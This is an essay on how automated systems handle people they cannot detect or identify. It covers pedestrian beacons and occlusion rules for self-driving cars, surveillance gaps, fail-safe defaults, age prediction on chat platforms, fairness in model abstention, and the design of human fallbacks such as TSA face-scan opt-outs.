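A traffic lane is only about three and a half metres wide, so with a location error of 20 metres, a car can't tell whether the phone's owner is in the road, on the pavement or inside a shop. It would have to ignore the signal or brake for many people who aren't in its way. The European Cyclists' Federation remarks in *Automated vehicles, connected transport technologies and cycling* that a car in Amsterdam would beep at its driver every tenth of a second. Ultra-wideband radio was accurate enough to be useful, but the test used developers' circuit boards and a pedestrian who stood still.

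The main objection concerns people who don't carry a beacon, and better accuracy wouldn't answer it. ECF asks whether equipping bicycles would shift the risk to pedestrians, and whether children walking to school would need a device too. Suppose 80% of pedestrians carry beacons, which halve their risk at blind corners. Carmakers then let their cars take a corner faster when no beacon is transmitting, which doubles the risk for pedestrians without one. Total injuries fall by a fifth ($0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$), even though people without a beacon now face four times the risk of people with one and make up half of the injured.

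People without a beacon may also be blamed for their injuries. ECF reports that cyclists seriously injured by motor vehicles already risk losing compensation because they weren't wearing a helmet, and asks whether a court would treat a missing beacon the same way. As more people carry beacons, going without one looks more like negligence. According to Streetsblog's *Wear a Sensor Everywhere Just to Stay Alive?* (2018), the national association of American city transport officials said it should be non-negotiable that self-driving cars operate safely without relying on external sensors.

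That is the right condition, and beacons can meet it. A car can slow down when it detects a beacon's signal, as long as it never takes the lack of one as a reason to speed up.

Cars can also share what their sensors detect, so that one with a clear view can warn another whose view is blocked. *Mitigating Vulnerable Road Users Occlusion Risk Via Collective Perception* (2024) estimated from real traffic data that this would reduce the occlusion of pedestrians and cyclists by at least 40% if a quarter of vehicles took part, and eliminate it if all of them did. The study did not model a realistic radio link, and sharing doesn't help when no other car has a view. But pedestrians don't need to carry a device, so a child without a phone gets the same protection as anyone else.

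### Watched by one system and missing from another

Many people who seem short of data are on file in several places, but not where a record would help them. Madden, Gilman and colleagues (2017) argue in *Privacy, Poverty, and Big Data* that scoring systems can unfairly exclude poor Americans from credit and also unfairly target them for predatory marketing. States have required single mothers on public assistance to undergo drug tests and fingerprinting, and have tested their children's DNA, so a mother may have her fingerprints on file but no credit score.

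*The Surveillance Gap* (Gilman and Green, 2018) describes people who are invisible to the institutions that provide help and legal protection, including undocumented immigrants, day labourers, homeless people and people with felony convictions. For instance, a day labourer without pay slips has little proof when an employer withholds wages. The article relies on case studies and doesn't estimate how many people are in this position, but it makes a good case that too much privacy can also harm people.

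Gilman and Green also give a reason why the two conditions go together. They cite the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who found that people who have had contact with the police tend to avoid hospitals, banks, formal jobs and schools, probably because these places keep records. If so, being recorded in one system leads people to avoid others, and a new database meant to close the gap could widen it.

Buying existing data may not help much either. Before the 2020 census, advisers to the US Census Bureau considered using government records and commercial databases to find people the census usually misses. They recommended against it because the government records covered white people better than racial minorities.

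A national identity scheme is the most ambitious way to collect more data on unseen people. When Governor Terry McAuliffe of Virginia tried to restore voting rights to people with felony convictions, his office couldn't find thousands of them, although the prison and parole systems had once tracked them all. With a population register, it might have found them. Gilman and Green note that most European countries have identity cards, some of them compulsory, and that the United States has no equivalent. They go too far in suggesting that the surveillance gap doesn't exist in Europe, where governments also struggle to keep track of undocumented residents. An identity number also establishes only who someone is. In Jharkhand, families with valid ration cards lost their food rations because nobody had linked the cards to their identity numbers.

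### When a missing record protects someone

Tucker exempts people who choose to leave no data, and one of her examples shows how records can be used against the people in them. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency was using federal housing data to identify citizens in public housing who lived with undocumented people. Families give a housing office information to get a home, and a later government can use the same records to evict them.

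Whether to be recorded therefore depends on who else may get the record. Let $b$ be the value of the service, $p$ the chance that the record reaches someone who will use it against the person, and $L$ the loss if that happens. Applying makes sense only if

$$b > pL$$

Suppose a family could get food assistance worth $3,000, and would give up $300,000 to prevent a parent's deportation. If the chance that applying leads to deportation is above 1%, the family is better off not applying. A family whose data puts no one at risk should apply. Gilman and Green report that about 4.5 million children who are US citizens have undocumented parents, and that these parents are often too frightened to claim benefits their children are entitled to. A longer application form would discourage these parents even more.

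People fleeing abuse also have to weigh the benefits of sharing data against the risk of being found, in their case by an abuser. Reporting their rent could put their new address on their credit file. A beacon that always broadcasts the same identifier could let anyone with a suitable receiver detect when a particular person comes home.

Hiding also harms people. Undocumented people who avoid officials go without medical care and don't report crimes against them. Gilman and Green conclude that the remedy is to give the people concerned more control, not to increase surveillance. Their best example comes from Seattle, which planned to make homeless people supply information to a tracking database. A coalition of shelters and tent camps threatened to move all its residents into the public parks, and after long mediation the city made the database voluntary. People could get services without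 giving any information, and shelters didn't have to take part to receive funding. The change meant the city might get less federal money for homeless services.

### Knowing that someone is there, and knowing who

Seattle could make that concession because a shelter can give someone a bed without knowing their name. Many services need only to detect that a person is present, including automatic brakes, doors, street lights and crossings that hold traffic until a slow walker reaches the kerb. A bus company can count passengers to decide how many buses to run, and counting a building's occupants can help check that everybody has left in a fire. The case for collecting more data on unseen people is strong for all these services, because someone who wants to stay unknown loses very little by being sensed.

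Other services have to know who the person is because they must recognise them later. A lender has to find the borrower again, a doctor has to open the right patient's notes, and a screening programme has to know whom it has already invited. A service that doesn't need to recognise the same person later has no reason to ask for a name.

Some services need to know only one fact about a person. The Tennessee agencies described earlier can confirm that a survivor of domestic violence is eligible without learning their home address.

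Systems built to detect people can easily start to identify them. A camera that detects pedestrians also records their faces, and Varughese and colleagues note that collecting such images in public may require special authorisation. The Register's *Slap visibility beacons on bikes so they can chat to auto autos* (2018) warns that regulators and local councils could use cyclists' beacons to track their journeys. Even a beacon that transmits no name identifies its owner fairly well if it spends every night at one address and every weekday at another. To prevent this, designers can have beacons change their identifiers often, have cars share positions and speeds instead of pictures, and delete the data once the car has passed.

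Deciding whether to check identity is harder when a service hands out something valuable, because the check also stops people from claiming twice. A soup kitchen that doesn't ask for names will sometimes feed the same person twice, but it loses only a meal each time. Paying someone two pensions every month would be too expensive to ignore. For benefits in between, such as India's grain rations, a government should weigh the cost of double claims against the number of people the identity check would leave without food.

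## Safe defaults when the system does not know who is there

Even a service that asks for very little data will sometimes lack a fact it needs. A car can't detect anything behind a parked van, a benefits office may still be waiting for a payslip, and a chatbot may have no reliable record of a new user's age. Whatever the system does in the meantime is its default, even if it does nothing. For example, a traffic light that stays red because its detector missed a cyclist leaves the cyclist waiting.

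Designers generally agree that a default should be safe, but they don't always say for whom. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't come in through and people inside may use only in an emergency. If the exit has an electric lock, a fire may cut its power. Manufacturers sell both "fail-secure" locks, which stay shut without power and protect the stock, and "fail-safe" locks, which open and protect the people inside.

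### Refusing by default

In computer security, the usual default is to refuse access. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975, in a list of design principles that teachers still use. A program should let people in only if someone has given them permission. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone mistakenly left off a list of people to let in gets locked out and complains, whereas an intruder left off a list of people to keep out may get in unnoticed.

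That argument works well for files on a shared computer, where the person locked out knows the file exists. It is much weaker for a service that people don't know they are missing. The NHS screening computers followed the 1975 rule exactly, inviting only patients with an approved registration, and the mistake lasted sixteen years. In a welfare office, the argument can even support the opposite default, because an auditor can find the record of a wrongful payment, but a family that never received a payment may leave no record.

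Massacci raises a different objection in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*. In 1975, refusing a request did no harm because the user was left with the same information as before. Software now controls heating, cars and aircraft, and refusing someone control of a machine can be dangerous. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded a heating system's internet connection with traffic. The heaters restarted to restore the connection, failed, and kept restarting until the heating went off. Getting it working again took a freezing week and a manual disconnection. Massacci points out that the outcome could have been worse if the software had also refused manual access.

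American government guidance that Massacci cites tells operators to choose whether a system should fail open or closed, but not how to choose.

### A test for caution

One way to choose is to compare expected costs, as in the earlier test for emergency braking. That test counted the cost of a false stop only when nobody was there. Here the cost of caution, $C$, is the same either way, as when a car slows down for every parked van. If $p$ is the probability that someone is there whom the system would otherwise harm, and $H$ is the harm that caution would prevent, the system should act as if a person is present when

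$$pH > C$$

Suppose slowing down for a van costs the people in the car and behind it five cents' worth of time, and a child's death counts as a $10 million loss. Slowing down is then worthwhile if its chance of saving a child is better than one in 200 million.

Braking hard is another matter, because the car behind may not stop in time. If $r$ is the chance that the caution itself injures someone and $R$ is the harm from that injury, the condition becomes

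$$pH > C + rR$$

If one hard stop in 10,000 causes an injury costing $100,000, each stop has an expected cost of $10 on top of the lost time. The threshold then rises to about one in a million, 200 times the threshold for slowing down gently. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much better it can be to slow down early.

The test has two weaknesses. Designers rarely know $p$, so they often have to ask which mistake would be worse. The costs and benefits also go to different people. The passengers lose the five cents and the child gains the protection, so a company that counted only its customers' time would hardly ever slow down.

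### Stopping within the distance that is clear

For a car, there is a simple default that doesn't require knowing $p$. The car should always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear. If $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time before the brakes act, $a$ the deceleration and $d$ the clear distance, then

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts braking, and the second is the distance it needs to stop after that. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

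$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car with 30 metres of clear view can drive at about 58 km/h and still stop within that distance. With 10 metres, it can drive at about 30 km/h. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) use the same formula with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². They note that in winter a car may decelerate at less than 1 m/s².

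| Clear distance | 0.5 s, 6 m/s² | 1 s, 6.5 m/s² | 1 s, 1 m/s² (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 24 km/h | 13 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 51 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 71 km/h | 33 km/h |

Parked vans make the rule much harder to follow. Someone could step out from in front of the van, so the clear distance ends there and shrinks to nothing as the car draws level. A car that followed the rule literally would slow almost to a halt beside every van.

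What saves the car from this is that a pedestrian needs time to reach its lane. If the gap between the van and the car's path is $g$ and the pedestrian moves at speed $u$, that time is $\tau = g/u$. When the car is closer than $v\tau$, it gets past before the pedestrian can step in front of it (though the pedestrian could still walk into its side). So the car only has to be able to stop within $v\tau$:

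$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\tau, \quad \text{which gives} \quad v \le 2a(\tau - t)$$

The next table applies this with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 m/s². The walking speed is 1.6 m/s, which Graubohm and colleagues take from a safety standard. The running speed is 10 km/h, which they say even young children can reach.

| Gap beside the van | Someone walks out | A child runs out |
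|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 km/h | Almost a standstill |
| 2 m | 32 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 3 m | 59 km/h | 25 km/h |

Moving a metre further away from parked vehicles therefore helps more than any plausible improvement in the brakes. Graubohm and colleagues also treat keeping that distance as the most important precaution, and they recommend slowing down where the street is too narrow for it.

A simulation of such a street had three large camper vans, a gap of 32.5 centimetres and a speed limit of 30 km/h. A car that ignored the hidden spaces took 16.8 seconds to drive through. Planning for the one-second reaction time and a walking pedestrian raised that to 29.1 seconds, and the car dropped below walking pace at each van. Planning for the worst case in everything, with black ice, a slow reaction and pedestrians sprinting at an athlete's speed, raised it to 76.0 seconds. The middle setting was uncomfortable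 and still wouldn't have protected a running child.

### What standards let a car assume

No carmaker could sell a car that crawled past every van, so developers decide which hidden people the car may ignore. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driving-technology company Mobileye, is the best-known attempt to write such decisions down. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the rules in full. A car must plan for every place it can't see to contain a road user moving at any possible speed, except in situations classed as unreasonable under the rules. The exception covers one of the paper's examples, a child behind a parked car. The car may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump into its path, because planning for the worst everywhere would be "over defensive".

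The paper also proves that if everyone on the road follows its rules, nobody collides. That proof doesn't help with a four-year-old chasing a ball, who can't be expected to follow them. German law is stricter, according to Graubohm and colleagues, because it lets drivers trust that adults, but not children, will obey the traffic rules.

Graubohm and colleagues found that another Mobileye document implies the opposite. Under its rule, a car is not to blame for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden position only if, from the moment the pedestrian appears, the car stops accelerating and its average speed stays below the pedestrian's. To meet that condition, a car might have to drive at less than 10 km/h before anyone appears. RSS mainly determines who is to blame for a crash, not how many children get hurt.

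The engineering association IEEE has a standard, IEEE 2846, on which assumptions about other road users developers may build into cars. Its working group's overview, IEEE (2022), says developers must consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. One of its scenarios is an intersection where something blocks the view. The developer has to set upper limits on a hidden pedestrian's movements, such as acceleration and change of direction, but the developer chooses the numbers and the standard sets no pass mark.

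The speed the formula above allows depends heavily on the assumed pedestrian speed. The working group's review of research found pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter. With a three-metre gap, the formula allows 65 km/h if the pedestrian moves at the average speed and almost no speed if the pedestrian moves at the maximum. IEEE has since amended the standard and published a recommended practice for applying it, but warns that following the practice doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

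A third standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor's inability to see through a van. It requires developers to analyse the risk that remains after they have done what they can, and compare it with a criterion for acceptable risk. Graubohm and colleagues object that there is no agreed criterion, and that developers shouldn't set it alone. EU rules from 2022 are nominally stricter, requiring a self-driving car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. This can be physically impossible, since a car at 30 km/h travels more than four metres in the half second before its brakes take effect.

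Testing how a car responds to a hidden road user is difficult because, if the car slows down early, a dummy on a fixed timetable will have crossed before the car arrives. *OnCue* (2026) addresses this timing problem in simulation by generating scenes in which a hidden road user comes into view and reaches the point of contact at requested times.

Graubohm and colleagues are right that the public should have a say in this, because choosing any setting that lets cars go faster than a crawl means accepting that they will hit some children. But the debate lacks its most important number, how often people step out from behind parked vehicles. Robotaxi companies could supply it from their recordings. Cities can also remove the problem at the worst places by banning parking there.

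### Traffic lights that serve everyone in turn

Many traffic lights turn green for a side street only when a detector registers somebody waiting. The detector is often a loop of wire under the road that carries a current, and metal above the loop changes its electrical properties. When a loop breaks, engineers usually want the equipment to behave as if a vehicle were always there, a setting they call recall, so the side street gets a green light in every cycle. If the side street is empty and takes up 15 seconds of a 90-second cycle, the main road loses a sixth of each cycle. That is a small loss compared with leaving drivers stuck at a permanent red light.

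A working loop can still miss a bicycle, which contains much less metal than a car and may stop away from the most sensitive part of the wire. The controller has no fault to respond to, so it never starts recall, and the cyclist has to wait for a car or ride through the red light. Several American states have made it legal to ride through after a reasonable wait, but cyclists must then find their own gap in the traffic. California instead requires new detectors at traffic lights to register bicycles.

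Most safe defaults start when the system registers that information is missing, so they don't help someone it has wrongly recorded as absent. A car approaching a van can work out which part of the street it can't see, but it gets no such warning about a pedestrian in plain view whom its detector misses.

The default must not depend on the detector if it is to protect people whom a working detector misses. A signal controller could serve every approach at least once every three minutes, whether or not the loops detect anyone. No cyclist would then wait longer than that, and serving an empty side street would take up about 8% of the main road's time. Some cities similarly show pedestrians the walk signal in every cycle, whether or not anyone has pressed the button.

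### Paying before the documents arrive

A benefits office waiting for documents can protect its budget by paying nothing until they arrive, or it can protect the applicant by paying now and checking later. Several American programmes pay first. Under presumptive eligibility, a hospital can enrol a patient in Medicaid immediately, based on the patient's own answers about income and household. This temporary cover lasts until the state decides on a full application, or for at most two months if the patient never files one. If the patient turns out not to qualify, the programme still pays for the treatment already given.

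Food assistance works similarly for people with almost no money. The office must provide benefits within seven days and can postpone every check except identity. An applicant without identity documents can have someone who knows them vouch for their identity. Supplemental Security Income can pay disabled people with very low incomes for up to six months while the agency decides on their disability, if their condition is very likely to qualify.

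Suppose a month of food assistance is worth $300, and going without it does a qualifying family $900 worth of harm through debt and missed meals. If $q$ is the chance that the family qualifies, paying first is better when

$$900q > 300(1 - q)$$

which means whenever $q$ is above 25%. An office that refused to pay until it was certain would be treating a wasted $300 as far worse than a family without food.

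The office could reduce its losses by reclaiming the money from families who turn out not to qualify, but they will usually have spent it by then and would face a debt they didn't expect. Cautious families would stop applying, including some who qualify. Under Supplemental Security Income, the agency avoids this by not reclaiming the money if its only reason for denying the claim is that it found the person isn't disabled.

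Fraud is a serious objection to paying first. During the pandemic, American states paid emergency unemployment benefits quickly with weak identity checks, and official estimates put the resulting fraud at $100 billion or more. Much of it came from criminals who filed claims in other people's names. A calculation about one family doesn't account for someone who submits a thousand applications. The food assistance rule is a sensible compromise because checking identity first makes mass fraud much harder, while postponing the other checks spares honest applicants the wait for paperwork.

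People who already receive a benefit have an even stronger claim to this treatment, because the agency has found them eligible before. Yet Medicaid ends a person's coverage when a renewal form doesn't come back.

### Users whose age is unknown

An online service that can't tell whether a user is 15 or 35 still has to decide how to treat them. OpenAI has said that it puts teenagers' safety first when it conflicts with privacy and freedom. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day when the person uses it, and their stated age. When the company lacks confidence or information, it defaults to "a safer experience", which it elsewhere calls an under-18 experience.

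Since August 2026, ChatGPT has placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes. This version limits graphic violence; sexual, romantic or violent role play; dangerous challenges; and content that promotes extreme dieting. Users can still learn, create and ask questions with it.

The estimate can change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, says such users get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They verify it through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or a government ID, or in Italy possibly both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. In January, OpenAI had promised a fast, simple way back for anyone wrongly placed in the under-18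 version. The help page still promises this to adults moved there by a new estimate, but tells others to check whether verification is available for their account. A fault in the phone apps was showing the verification option even to people who couldn't use it.

The chat platform Discord began sorting its users into age groups in September 2026, using signals such as account age and the kinds of communities a person has joined. Discord says it doesn't look at messages or calls, and that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. With over 200 million monthly users, up to 20 million people could still have to.

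Discord sorts its users into adults, teenagers and people it calls "unconfirmed". Discord says new accounts start as unconfirmed and stay that way until it has enough information. Unconfirmed users can use the service, but they cannot access some adult content and settings. This is better than grouping all users of uncertain age with teenagers, because the record distinguishes a user Discord believes is 15 from one it knows nothing about.

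Other services are stricter. In January 2026 the game platform Roblox began requiring an age check from anyone who wants to use its chat, which applies the 1975 rule to children's conversations.

Whether a service should restrict users whose age it can't determine depends partly on how many of them are likely to be minors. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 minors. Its software confidently recognises 800 of the adults, mistakes five minors for adults, and is unsure about the remaining 100 adults and 95 minors. Restricting everyone in the unsure group is justified if giving a minor unrestricted access is at least slightly worse than restricting an adult. If only 1% of the 1,000 users were minors, the same software would be unsure about roughly 110 adults and nine or ten minors. Giving a minor unrestricted access would then have to be about 12 times as bad as restricting an adult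 to justify the same default. Restricting unknown users may therefore suit a gaming platform but not a tax adviser's chatbot, which probably has few users who are minors.

In both cases the default does not protect minors whom the software mistakes for adults. Their number depends on the software's error rate, and Discord says only that its accuracy matches what biometric methods can achieve. *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a similar complaint, that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products get the benefit of the doubt.

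How much a restrictive default burdens adults depends on what they lose and what they must hand over to get it back. Losing violent role play matters little to most people, but it matters more to a novelist who uses ChatGPT to draft a thriller. Handing over identity documents is a greater burden. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users from a customer support contractor. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age.

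Discord delayed its original 2026 age verification plan, which offered only a face scan or an identity document, after users objected. *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy* (Washenko, 2026) describes the new options as privacy-focused. For example, an adult can use a credit card or let Apple or Google share an age range without a date of birth. These options are improvements, but each requires another organization to have a record of the person. An adult with no credit card, an old phone and a face that the software misreads may be unable to lift the restrictions. The people left restricted are therefore often those whom lenders can't score and border gates reject.

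On balance, systems should restrict sexual role play and similar content by default when they don't know a user's age, because adults lose little and can regain access. They should not restrict medical information or news this way, because adults who can't prove their age would lose something they need. OpenAI's version of this default is defensible as long as the restrictions stay narrow, but the company should offer every adult a way to verify their age, including a method that requires neither a selfie nor an identity document.

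### Choosing a default and keeping track of it

When a system does not know who is there, its default should guard against the worse mistake, so a car should yield, a food programme should pay, and a bank should refuse a stranger who asks to empty an account. The same system may need several defaults. For example, a hospital should treat an unidentified patient in an emergency but refuse an unidentified caller who asks for that patient's records.

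When it is unclear which mistake is worse, the better default is the one that people can undo. A driver who has slowed down can speed up again, and an office can stop a provisional payment next month. Cruise's robotaxi took an action that could not be undone when it pulled over by default with a woman underneath it. The person affected must also be able to undo the default. Closing an account until its owner sends a passport is easy for the company to undo, but not for an owner without a passport.

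People can challenge a default only if they know the system has applied one to them. OpenAI emails users it has moved, and Discord shows an "unconfirmed" label that users see only if they look in the settings. A useful notice would state which fact is missing, what the system has done in the meantime, and how to change that without repeating the failed check, for instance by contacting a member of staff.

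The system should also record each time it uses a default and what turned out to be true. If a benefits office finds that 90% of the families it paid provisionally did qualify, it has measured the $q$ in its calculation and can justify paying sooner. If a car's recordings show that somebody stepped out from behind one van in every 100,000, its developers can replace their guess for $p$ with a measured rate. These records need protection, because a lender or insurer that obtained a list of "unconfirmed" people could easily start treating the label as a bad sign.

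## Human and offline routes for people the system cannot handle

Some people, such as adults with no passport, can never supply a missing fact in the form the software accepts, so waiting doesn't help them. They need a fallback (another route to the same service), such as a clerk, a paper form or a simpler check. The software sometimes directs them to it, but otherwise they have to find it themselves.

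### When a model passes a case on

A model that can abstain calculates a confidence score $\hat{c}(x)$ for each input $x$. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$. The model decides the case if $\hat{c}(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise passes it on, usually to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides.

Raising the threshold normally makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but the average can hide what happens to a small group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

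| | Applicants | Accuracy if the model decides every case | Passed to a person | Accuracy on the cases the model keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 91% | 200 (22%) | 97% |
| Group B | 100 | 70% | 50 (50%) | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 88.9% | 250 (25%) | 95.2% |

Abstaining improves the overall figure by more than six points but widens the gap between the groups from 21 points to 27. In group A, the model made 81 errors, and abstaining caught the 60 that were low-confidence. In group B, the model made 30 errors, and abstaining missed the half that were high-confidence.

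Whether group B benefits depends on what happens to the cases the model passes to reviewers. If reviewers get 96% of them right, final accuracy is about 97% for group A and 83% for group B, and the gap shrinks to 14 points. If reviewers do no better than the model would have, neither group benefits. If no one reviews these cases, half of group B gets no decision.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy on the cases a model keeps. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One task was to spot fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

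Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets but did much less for the worst-served group. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, having the model decide half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test on hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the model was more confident about that group when it was wrong.

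The explanation uses a quantity called the margin, $M$, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Abstaining removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so the accuracy on the rest is

$$\frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the abstention threshold is also 1. Abstaining raises the group's accuracy from 69% to 82% if the curve is centred on 0.5, but lowers it from 40% to 32% if the curve is centred on −0.25. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetrical curves, a group's accuracy before abstention determines whether abstaining helps or hurts it.

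That result suggests fixing the model before adding a threshold. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining improved accuracy for each group. This training requires a group label for every example, and developers often don't have those labels.

Later papers examine whose cases systems pass to a human. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about small subgroups and proposes abstaining only when the data contradict every fixed answer, so that a model doesn't abstain on a group just because it is small.

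A designer can instead cap the error rate for each group, but *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a group with a high error rate will then get fewer answers. In the invented example, a 10% cap would force the model to decline to answer many more of group B's cases, perhaps nearly all.

Abstention rates need not differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions, with the models set to abstain on a fifth of cases. They abstained on between 19% and 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. They abstained more often for older pupils (22% to 29%, against 15% to 18% for the youngest), probably because older pupils' questions were harder.

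### Giving a person several possible answers

A model can also pass an uncertain case to a person with a shortlist of possible answers. One method, conformal prediction, produces a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The list is longer when the model is less certain.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether conformal prediction sets help everyone equally. They recruited 600 people online and gave each 50 questions. Some had to name the occupation of a person in a photograph or short biography, and others the emotion in a recorded voice. A quarter worked without help, and the rest saw prediction sets made in one of three ways.

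The table compares two of the methods. Each figure is the improvement in the odds of a right answer for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so a figure of 1 would mean all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
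| Emotion from a voice, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks, although researchers had widely accepted it as the fair standard. A model can raise coverage for a group that is harder to predict only by adding answers to that group's sets, and longer sets are less useful to the people reading them. In the photograph task, the difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 occupations.

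Several results for single groups could be due to chance, and the volunteers were not doctors or benefits officers. But the pattern was consistent across the tasks, and Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of equal size. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) likewise criticises equal coverage for ignoring how people use the sets and what happens to those affected.

### People who never trigger abstention

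Abstention can't help someone the system has not registered, because without an input $x$ there is no confidence score $\hat{c}(x)$ to fall below the threshold. The larger version of YOLOv12, for example, missed 5.5% of people in the European tests even when every box counted, so no threshold could have sent those people to a more careful check.

If staff deal promptly with every case the model passes on, the fallback can look complete even though patients missing from the model's list get no help. To reach those patients, the fallback has to be open to people the model never referred.

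### What makes a fallback equal

People can use a fallback only if they know about it before the main route fails or shuts them out. A telephone number that appears only after someone logs in is no use to a person who can't log in. Staff must also have the authority to give people the same outcome as the main route. The Indian childcare worker trying to get an app to match a mother's face already knew the mother, but that wasn't enough to confirm her identity.

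The fallback should also take no longer and cost no more than the main route, which depends heavily on staffing. If people arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$, and a desk serves them at an average rate $\mu$ with random variation, the average time from joining the queue to leaving the desk is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

If one clerk can serve 60 people an hour, the average visitor spends two minutes waiting and being served when 30 people arrive each hour, six minutes when 50 arrive and 20 minutes when 57 arrive. An office that saves money by keeping its only clerk busy nearly all the time will therefore have a slow fallback, even if the clerk works hard.

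Using the fallback must not mark a person as suspect. Staff can reasonably check a document that looks forged, but they should not give someone an extra search for choosing the staffed desk. That penalises them for withholding data, just as charging them more for insurance would. It also helps if many people use the desk for ordinary reasons, such as a broken camera or a worn passport, because using it then reveals very little about any of them.

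### Refusing a face scan at the airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at American airports, photographs travellers and compares the photo with the one on their identity document. Travellers may refuse and have an officer check the document instead. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) reported in late November that travellers could still refuse, and that doing so almost certainly has no major repercussions.

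*Comply to Fly* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) draws on 420 travellers' accounts from 91 airports, which the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, collected between March 2024 and June 2025. Of these travellers, 411 said clearly whether they had asked to opt out.

| What happened | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Asked, and opted out | 195 |
| Asked, but did not manage to opt out | 29 |
| Asked, but could not tell whether it had worked | 13 |
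| Did not know they could ask | 83 |
| Had the scan before they could ask | 48 |
| Were uncomfortable asking, or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask, for none of these reasons | 8 |

Of the travellers who asked for the fallback, 82% got it, which is fairly good by the usual measure. That rate excludes the 166 travellers who didn't know about the fallback, had no chance to ask or didn't dare. Some of them would have been happy with the scan, so they can't all count as failures, but an agency that recorded only requests and refusals would know nothing about them.

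The route was hard to find. Of the travellers, 55.5% saw no sign about opting out, and 99% said no officer had told them about it. One traveller described the notice in San Francisco as a letter-sized sheet, readable only from right in front of the scanner.

Opting out could also be slow. Officers set 27 travellers aside for extra manual screening, and the delay contributed to one of them missing a flight. Another waited about ten minutes while officers fetched the equipment for a manual check. But the procedure need not take long. A traveller in Las Vegas asked to opt out, handed over a licence and went straight through.

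Some officers treated a refusal as suspicious or insulting. Of the 192 travellers who described their treatment by officers, 130 reported negative treatment. Officers gave 23 travellers false information, for example that the scan was compulsory, that refusing would put them on a list, or that someone would call the police. An officer told US senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause a delay, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*.

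These percentages don't represent travellers in general. The League spread its survey through its own newsletters and social media, and people with a bad experience had more reason to fill it in, so the share reporting hostility is probably too high. The share who didn't know they could refuse is probably too low, since the same campaign was telling people about that right. TSA's own figures are no more reliable, because its complaint forms had no category for face recognition. It identified only 97 complaints on the subject between May 2023 and February 2024.

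The problem extends beyond TSA and dates back to at least 2020. The Markup's *Can I Opt Out of Facial Scans at the Airport* (2020) describes how Allie Funk, a researcher, had to leave the boarding line, ask at an information desk and queue again to refuse an airline's scan before a flight to Tokyo.

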